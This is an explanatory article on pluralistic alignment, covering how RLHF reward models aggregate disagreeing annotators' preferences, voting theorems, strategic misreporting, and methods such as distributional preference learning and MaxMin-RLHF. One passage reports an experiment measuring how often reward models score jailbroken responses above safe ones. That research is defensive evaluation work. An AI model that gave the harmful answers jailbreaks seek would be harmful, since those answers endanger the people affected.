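# Pluralistic alignment: learning one AI policy from people who disagree

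## How AI systems learn from human comparisons, and what voting theory says about disagreement

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that serve people whose values and preferences differ. Most of the work concerns large language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. A language model has a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers first train the model to continue text, mostly from the web, and then adjust its policy using people's judgments of which responses are better. These people, called annotators, often disagree, but training produces a single policy. Training therefore includes an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective result. The voting rules used in elections are a familiar example. Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political theory much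 older than language models, studies these rules mathematically.

### From comparisons to a policy

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made it work with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips a second or two long and picked the better one. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to specify in a formula. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

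Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, an existing language model, and hired about 40 contractors as annotators. First, the annotators wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced a starting policy. Next, the annotators ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Last, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its responses scored highly, with the reward model's scores replacing the annotators' judgments.

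The reward model rests on an assumption about where comparisons come from, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by reducing a loss, which for a single comparison is

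loss = −log P(the chosen response preferred to the rejected one)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change it.

The reward model is an estimate, and a policy that pursues its scores without restraint will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The last step maximises

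average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the new policy's responses of the logarithm of new probability divided by old, and β sets the price of drifting. In theory the best policy has a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, include in their survey of the field: multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that start out equally likely, with a reward gap of one point. At β = 1 the trained policy gives the better one 73% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.99% of the time. A moderate lead among the annotators has become near-certainty in the policy.

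*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF in a wider family of methods that includes direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so what follows applies to it as well.

### When disagreement is not error

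The formula gives each response a single score for all annotators, so when an annotator picks the lower-scoring response, the choice can only be attributed to chance. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% probability that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice is.

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. They might all have the same taste, each choosing A about 73% of the time, or 73 of them might always choose A and the other 27 always choose B. With one judgment from each person, both cases produce the same data and the same fitted reward gap of one point. But in the first case A is better, and the policy should always give it. In the second, if the policy always gives A, the same 27 people get the option they like less every time.

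There is decent evidence for the first reading on some tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators who compared summaries agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority label of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected when averaging cancels out mistakes. The researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, although some may simply have deferred to their colleagues. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of their annotators and tested them on the rest. The models predicted preferences with 69.6% accuracy for the unseen annotators and 72.4% for the others, so the two groups' preferences cannot have been very different.

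That pool was narrow, though. The annotators had passed a screening test and worked from common instructions on prompts that were over 96% English, and Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to "a specific group of people" rather than to human values at large. A summary also has something close to a right answer. Whether a city should have more car-free streets does not, and more careful labeling will not make residents agree about it. Once disagreement is of that kind, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting a reward model is no longer just statistical estimation. The score is a collective verdict and the loss function is an aggregation rule, although nobody picked it for that purpose. (Under ideal conditions it ranks responses by their Borda scores, a method of counting votes from the 18th century.)

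### What counts as a good result for a group

Judging an aggregation rule requires a measure of how good an outcome is for the group. A person's utility is a number for how well an outcome suits them, and a social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number for the group. Three such functions recur in work on alignment. Utilitarian welfare is the sum or average of the utilities, Nash welfare is their product, and max-min welfare is the utility of the worst-off person.

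Suppose the population has two equal halves, each of which can be represented by one person. Response A gives both people a utility of 2. Response B gives the first person 3 and the second 1, while response C gives the first person 5 and the second 1.

| Response | Utilities | Utilitarian (average) | Nash (product) | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
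| C | 5 and 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between A and B, while max-min welfare and Nash welfare both favour A. Max-min welfare also favours A over C, and would do so however much the lucky half gained. Nash welfare falls between the utilitarian and max-min positions, accepting the inequality once the lucky half gets more than 4. Calculation alone can't settle which function to use, because someone has to decide how much one person's gain can excuse another's loss.

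If annotators only name the response they prefer, A ties with B and also with C. These labels don't record how strongly each annotator prefers a response, which is the only difference between B and C. Any method that relies on such labels can therefore deliver a lower average utility than is achievable. The usual worst-case measure of this loss is distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

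### What the voting theorems assume

Even without utilities, it is hard to find a sensible way to combine rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three alternatives: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and then recounts, elects A. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, elects B. These majorities form a cycle, since most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

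Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble is general. He considered rules that take a ranking from each of finitely many people and return a collective ranking of at least three alternatives. He asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive, so that it has no gaps and no circles.
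- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more alternatives, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's strict preferences always prevail. Majority vote also meets them when there are only two alternatives.

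Most practical rules violate the last condition. In the example, suppose everyone moves A to the bottom of the ballot and leaves B and C in their old order. The Borda count now puts B ahead of C by 36 points to 33, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. This is a problem for language models because the other alternatives are whatever responses the model happened to generate. The problem doesn't go away when a training set contains only a sample of people and questions, since Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proved results much like Arrow's for rules that use only such a sample.

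Arrow assumed that people report their rankings honestly. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975), in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, independently asked what happens when people can lie. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose a single winner from people's rankings, without using chance or restricting what people may prefer. If at least three alternatives can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if one person always gets their favourite among the possible winners. Gibbard also proved a broader result. Unless one person can dictate the outcome or fewer than three outcomes are possible, no procedure free of chance can guarantee everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so replacing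 rankings with ratings or comparisons does not solve the problem.

The theorem shows that someone could gain by lying in some possible situation, but not how often annotators would have such an opportunity or notice it. Conitzer and colleagues observe that people who know little about others' preferences are less able to manipulate the outcome, but compare relying on that ignorance to security through obscurity in computing.

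A language model's policy is a set of probabilities, so results about voting rules that use chance are relevant to it. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied whether chance helps prevent strategic voting. Each person submits a ranking without ties, and the rule assigns a probability to each alternative. A rule is strategyproof if no one can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities fit their true ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules in which a single person's ballot determines the probabilities and rules in which only two fixed alternatives can win. Examples include picking one ballot at random and adopting its first choice, and picking two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them.

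A further mild requirement is that an alternative gets no probability if everyone ranks the same other one above it. With three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof rules that meet it are random dictatorships, which pick a person at random, with fixed probabilities, and do what that person prefers. Such a rule is fair in a way, but it can be wasteful. For example, if one person values X at 1, Y at 0 and a compromise at 0.9, and another values Y at 1, X at 0 and the compromise at 0.9, then picking between them with equal probability gives each 0.5 on average, when both could have had 0.9. Gibbard showed that if we also require that no other lottery would be better for everybody, the rule must be an ordinary dictatorship. He regarded the strategyproof rules as "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide.

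The remaining way out is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, as the numbers on a rating scale do, and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median of an odd number of peaks beats every other alternative in a majority vote, and that choosing it is strategyproof. If your peak is below the median, reporting a lower one doesn't change the median, and reporting one above the median can only move the outcome further from your peak.

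*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies every strategyproof rule that meets three conditions: people report only their peaks, the rule treats everyone alike, and it never picks an outcome when another would suit everyone better. These are exactly the rules that add fixed ballots, one fewer than the number of people, and take the median of all the ballots. With three people and a scale from 0 to 10, fixed ballots at 0 and 10 cancel out and leave the median of the three peaks. Two fixed ballots at 10 would select the highest peak.

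Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how this could affect feedback on a model. Three annotators rate a response, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the system takes the average, 5, the first annotator can report 0 and lower it to 4, which is closer to their honest rating. If the system takes the median, the result is 6 whether they report 3 or 0. But the median removes the incentive to misreport only for annotators whose sole aim is to bring the collective rating near their own. Moulin's theorem does not cover someone who cares which of several responses the policy ends up giving. The theorem also assumes that the options lie along a line, which responses to an open-ended prompt seldom do, and Moulin thought it would be difficult to extend to two dimensions.

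### One policy for many people

Researchers had connected voting with machine ethics before chatbots made the question pressing. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a voting-based system for ethical decisions, which learned people's preferences from their comparisons in driverless-car dilemmas and combined them to decide new cases. The connection with RLHF became clearer at a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety in Berkeley in December 2023, which led to a position paper by Conitzer and colleagues. They asked who should give feedback and in what form, and they proposed making the aggregation step explicit. For instance, a jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and a deliberately chosen voting rule could merge the rankings before a reward model was trained on them.

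*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF treats human variation as noise when it is signal, and distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about expanding car-free streets. The Overton model would present the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change. The steerable model, if told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, would reason from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the population favored the three options, the distributional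 model would give each answer at those rates.

The Overton aim of covering every reasonable view risks false balance, and someone must decide which views are reasonable. The distributional aim of matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that tied a pluralistic aim to an identifiable group of people. Most pursued the steerable or distributional aim, and only four pursued the Overton aim.

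Some disagreements do not require aggregating preferences. If one user likes terse answers and another likes long ones, a model can give each what they want. This personalization fails when people care about what the system tells others. A person who does not want chatbots to explain bomb-making to anyone gains nothing from a personal version that refuses while everyone else's complies. Stanford University's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls such preferences nosy and says they are common in AI. The methods in the following sections therefore produce a single policy for everyone. It may choose its answers randomly and take different approaches to different prompts, but it does not change with the user.

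The same four questions apply to each method. Does it collect comparisons, rankings, ratings or something richer from people? How does it combine their reports into one policy? How much welfare do people get from that policy, by which of the measures above, and under what assumptions? What can a person gain by misreporting their preferences?

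## Standard practice: one reward model fitted to everyone's labels

Developers usually pool all annotators' comparisons and fit a single Bradley-Terry reward model to them, and the model's input doesn't include who made each comparison. Under ideal conditions, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, which explains many of the strengths and weaknesses of standard RLHF.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

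Take one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often, and often enough to reveal the exact share of people who prefer y to z, written P(y, z). Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score at all, independently of the others. With σ(t) short for 1 / (1 + e^−t), the average loss on a pair is

−P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

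If r(y) rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). That is the predicted share of people who prefer y, minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out for each response y:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y, z)

This is the first-order condition. Dividing both sides by the number of other responses turns the right-hand side into y's Borda score, which is the share of people who prefer y to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The left-hand side becomes the model's prediction of that score. Training therefore matches each response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response.

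If we count each response's comparison with itself as a tie, both sides increase by ½ and the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Sometimes no finite rewards fit the labels best, for instance when everyone prefers one response to all the rest. A small penalty on the squared rewards solves this without changing the order.

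The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Ernst Zermelo found the first-order condition in 1929 while working out how to rate players in a tournament, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. As Halpern and colleagues point out, Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. This is a poor assumption for votes, because the model requires comparisons to be independent. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008), which applies Zermelo's method to elections, notes that comparisons taken from ranked ballots are certainly not independent. The derivation above does not assume that the model generated the data. Anderson and others stated the link with Borda voting in nearly this form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

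Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every P(y, z) then becomes 1 or 0, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking responses by that share is the Copeland rule, another voting method, and it can change which response wins. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems reduce their labels this way, treating the size of the majority as noise.

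### How a majority's favourite can lose

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Then 60% prefer a to b, and 60% prefer a to c. Response b gets 40% against a and 100% against c, while c gets 40% against a and 0% against b. Each response's Borda score is the average of its two percentages, shown in the first column of numbers below.

| Response | Honest reports | The 60% report a, c, b |
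|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 |

So b wins, although 60% of people prefer a to b. Under the Copeland rule, a would win because it beats both b and c head to head. Solving the first-order condition gives fitted rewards of 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer b to a, when only 40% do. Reinforcement learning then magnifies this error. If all three answers start with equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained policy answers b about 95% of the time.

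Without *c*, honest reports would have made *a* the winner. With only *a* and *b*, a starting policy that chooses each equally often, and β = 1, the trained policy would choose *a* 60% of the time, as if a randomly drawn annotator had chosen. Everyone considers *c* worse than *b*, and including *c* only serves to give *b* a large score from the comparisons between them. Arrow's theorem would lead us to expect this failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

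The majority can also get its first choice by lying. If the 60% report the ranking a, c, b, then a wins with 0.6. Only slightly more than a third of them need to lie for this to work. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from the Borda result that annotators have an incentive to misreport, and that this makes deployed systems vulnerable.

The majority's lie is risky, though. If the 40% anticipate it, they can report c, b, a, which raises c's score to 0.7 and makes it the winner. They prefer c to a, so they gain by lying too, but the majority gets its last choice, and everyone would have preferred b. One annotator among thousands can change the winner only when the scores are nearly level, so an organised group is a more realistic threat.

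Still, there is a good case for b, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank a last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, so it tends to pick a compromise and rank polarizing responses lower. That is reasonable for a system that must give everyone the same answer. The usual complaint is that Borda favours bland responses, because a distinctive response that some people love and others hate will score worse than one nobody minds.

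Borda also suits pairwise data. Many voting methods award points according to a response's place on each ballot, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda is essentially the only one of these that can be computed from pairwise shares alone. Counting first places, for example, would require fuller rankings. Copeland also needs only pairwise shares, so developers could use it instead of Borda with the same data.

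### What pooled comparisons miss

Borda scores also differ from average utility, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show exactly how. A response's Borda score is its average percentile across people, where each person's percentile comes from ranking all the responses by that person's own utilities. Only the ranking counts, so a response that someone finds ten times as good as anything else gets the same credit as one that person finds only slightly better than the rest.

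They illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Reading about it takes them only a moment, but a poorer student may need the information to afford college at all. Including it therefore gives higher average utility, but pooled comparisons would lead the chatbot to leave it out because most people prefer the answer without it.

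Borda can also rank the wrong response first when, in every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average value. In another of their examples, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, but Borda puts b ahead of a, by 0.65 to 0.60, because 90% of people prefer b to c and only 60% prefer a to c.

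The fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if each person's utility for a response is the average utility plus an independent deviation, and the deviations follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible when the deviations come from careless mistakes, but much less plausible when they come from differences in values, because some responses divide people and others do not.

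A better fitting method would not fix the problem in general, because comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer a response. Any fixed method that uses only comparisons will rank average utilities in the wrong order for some population, and the distortion of standard RLHF grows as annotators' choices more sharply reflect differences in utility. Capping extreme utilities also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Taking reported intensities at face value would also encourage people to exaggerate.

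### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to show how much the response's value varies with the hidden context.

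They tried two versions. One predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and treats its score as normally distributed. If an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b:

loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores and uses the same principle. The spread does not represent a shortage of data, and it need not shrink however many comparisons annotators make.

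To detect hidden context in a whole dataset, they calculate how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between responses:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

A value near 1 means that the responses themselves account for nearly all the variation. A low value suggests hidden context, as does a wide spread for a single response.

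A small artificial test of the theory used numbers from 0 to 1 as the alternatives. Everyone's utility for a number below 0.8 was the number itself. For numbers above 0.8, half of people had a utility of twice the number and the rest had a utility of zero. As predicted, ordinary reward learning closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility. The distributional models gave wide spreads only for the alternatives people disagreed about.

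The larger experiment, from 2023, concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It used language models that are now several generations old. The data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators had judged about half the comparisons by how helpful the responses were and half by how harmless. Pooling the halves removes the record of which standard applied, but reward models could still predict it from the prompt, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and measured how often each one scored a jailbroken response above a safe one, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

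| Reward model | Labels used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

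The r² measure successfully detected the mixture of labels. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. However, the average scores from both distributional models favored jailbroken responses more often than the standard model's scores did. The improvement came entirely from scoring each response cautiously, by the 1st percentile of its distribution. A jailbroken response is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, so its distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low.

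The experiment tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on the results. The hidden context was also convenient, since most people agree that a doubtful answer to a dangerous request should lose. When the disagreement is between people rather than between instructions, scoring a response by the bottom of its distribution can penalize it just because it matters a great deal to a few people. A developer can use distributional preference learning to detect disagreement, but still has to decide what to do about it.

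### Near-duplicate responses

In the 60/40 example, b won because it did well against c, so the result depends on how often c appears in the sample. Suppose the language model generates many versions of each response, which annotators consider equivalent. Then b wins if versions of c make up more than a fifth of the sample, and a wins if they make up less, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. This matters in practice because language models tend to repeat the same few answers in slightly different words.

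Voting theorists call such near-copies clones and have long known that the Borda count is sensitive to them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapted the idea to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the existing rewards stay almost unchanged and the two similar responses get almost the same reward. They proved that the standard method, with the usual penalty on squared scores, is not robust in this sense.

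Their fix is to give less weight to responses in crowded regions. They represent each response as a point in a space of features, where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss weights each comparison in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, if the space is a unit square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Together they have 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

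The fitted rewards now rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a common type of answer doesn't count for more just because that answer has many versions. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method is robust to approximate clones if people's utilities change smoothly across the feature space. When the responses are spread evenly, it gives the same result as the standard method.

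They tried it on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini both to write descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest once they added clones. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets. They chose this case to show the problem and say that it is no evidence of how common the problem is. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas in real datasets a response may appear in only one comparison. Somebody also has to decide which texts count as similar, and two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in the feature space even though they recommend very different things.

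### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far, each response's score could be set independently. Under that assumption, the scores preserve any unanimous preference. If everyone prefers y to z, then y does at least as well as z against every third response and beats z directly, so y has the higher Borda score. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes all its scores from one shared set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that sharing parameters can be enough to reverse a preference that every annotator holds.

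They studied the simplest kind of shared formula, in a model they named linear social choice. Each response has a known list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every response. This corresponds to keeping a language model's internal representation of a text fixed and training only a final layer on top. Each annotator also judges by a weighted sum, but with their own weights, so the formula could represent any one annotator perfectly. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

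A two-feature version of their construction shows what goes wrong. Response a has features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). A majority of annotators value the second feature twice as much as the first, so they rank a, b, c. The rest want as little of the first feature as possible and don't care about the second, so they rank c, b, a. Annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, so the best fit puts a as far above b as it puts b above c. But a and b differ by one unit in only the first feature, while b and c differ by one unit in both. The gaps can be equal only if the second feature has a weight of zero, even though the majority values it most.

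Ge and colleagues then add a response c′ that has slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second, by the same amount. The majority prefer c′ to c because of the second feature, and the minority prefer it because of the first. The fitted reward, which ignores the second feature, ranks c′ below c. They also add near-copies of a and b to keep the three groups in balance, and prove that when the copies are close enough, the fit changes too little to correct the mistake.

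Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why the unanimous pair has so little influence. If annotators agreed about everything, the weights could grow until every pair was in the right order by a wide margin. Disagreement limits the size of the weights, because a large gap between the scores of a disputed pair raises the loss whichever response is ahead. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget that comparisons compete for. Pairs whose responses differ a lot, or differ in a common way, affect the loss most and take most of the budget. Responses c and c′ are nearly identical, so the loss on that pair is about 0.69 whichever is ahead, and correcting the order barely lowers it. If scores could be set freely, the model could have corrected this pair without disturbing anything else.

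A linear reward model that misorders two nearly identical responses also misorders every pair that differs in the same direction, however large the difference. If response A has much less of the first feature than response B and correspondingly more of the second, all these annotators will prefer A, but the reward model will rank it lower.

More flexible formulas do not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. Three annotators and two features are enough. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture of today's language models. However, their proofs fix the size of the model first and then construct responses that make it fail.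 Their polynomial example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is four for a linear formula and 112 for degree 10. The results therefore don't show that a large reward model trained on ordinary data makes this mistake, or how often.

Fitting only the majority's verdict on each pair can still violate unanimity, and Ge and colleagues proved that the same is true of every linear rule that uses only the direction of majorities. They found that this method does have a different property. If majorities agree with some ranking that the formula can produce, it returns that ranking. Their own rule has this property and also respects unanimity. Among the responses that some choice of weights can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, it picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. It then fills each later place in the same way. The rule is feasible to compute, but unlike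 current training, it does not minimize a loss over comparisons. Ge and colleagues stress that they were not trying to outperform existing methods.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. They proved that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs absent from the data, if at least two annotators differ and the comparisons' feature differences all have the same length and cover all directions evenly. Developers can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require them to reweight comparisons or collect more. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm for linear rewards that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model on artificial and real data.

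Thousands of annotators rarely all agree on a pair, so a guarantee about unanimous preferences applies to few comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy think the guarantee matters more when the voters are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and every pair is compared on each principle. A violation then means that the reward model gives the higher score to the response that is worse by every standard its developers wrote down.

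## Choosing a welfare function: MaxMin-RLHF and multi-party RLHF

When developers pool everyone's comparisons, the fitting procedure determines how people are weighed against each other. Developers can instead learn a separate reward for each person or group and train one policy to maximise a welfare function of those rewards, but then they have to choose that function themselves. Two methods from 2024 do this. MaxMin-RLHF finds groups among the annotators and trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. Multi-party RLHF assumes the groups are known and can use utilitarian, Nash or max-min welfare.

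### How badly one reward serves a minority

A pooled reward model learns a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, and *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this disadvantages a small group. Suppose 20% of annotators like brevity and pick the shorter of two responses 90% of the time, while the other 80% don't care about length and pick it 50% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, which is 8 percentage points above the majority's true rate and 32 below the minority's.

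Their lower bound restates this in terms of rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Let w be the pooled weights, w(u) the weights that describe group u, η(u) the group's share of the annotators, and D an upper limit on the length of any response's feature vector. Then

‖w − w(u)‖ ≥ ε (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

ε measures how unusual group u is. It is the distance between u's choice probabilities and those of some reference group, minus the largest such distance for any group other than u. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, which is 0.4 in the example. The bound follows because the logistic curve is never very steep, so two sets of weights must be some distance apart to produce clearly different choice probabilities.

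A second bound shows how the reward mismatch affects the policy. It gives a minimum gap between the group's score under a policy trained for that group alone and its score under a policy trained on the pooled reward. The score is the group's average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The minimum gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual, and as β falls. Chakraborty and colleagues state that it is proportional to ε(1 − η(u)), but their proof sketch squares the reward mismatch, which supports only a bound proportional to the square of ε(1 − η(u)). The squared bound is a weaker guarantee because ε(1 − η(u)) is below 1.

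Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is a little strong. If the groups really conflict, no shared policy can serve every group as well as a policy made for that group alone, so part of the gap comes from sharing a policy and would remain under any aggregation rule. The bound also assumes that a single Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the pooled choice rates, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of people with different Bradley-Terry rewards does not, in general, follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Neither objection affects the arithmetic of the 58% example.

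### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

Datasets seldom record which group an annotator belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF infers it by expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models when part of the data is hidden. The developer fixes the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Two steps then alternate:

- Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices taken together.
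- Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

If one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 (product 0.17) and a second model gives them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 (product 0.28), the annotator joins the second group. The process ends when the assignments stop changing. It requires a record of who made each comparison, and several comparisons from each person, because a single choice is weak evidence of which group someone belongs to.

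The policy then maximises

min over groups u of (average reward under r(u)) − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

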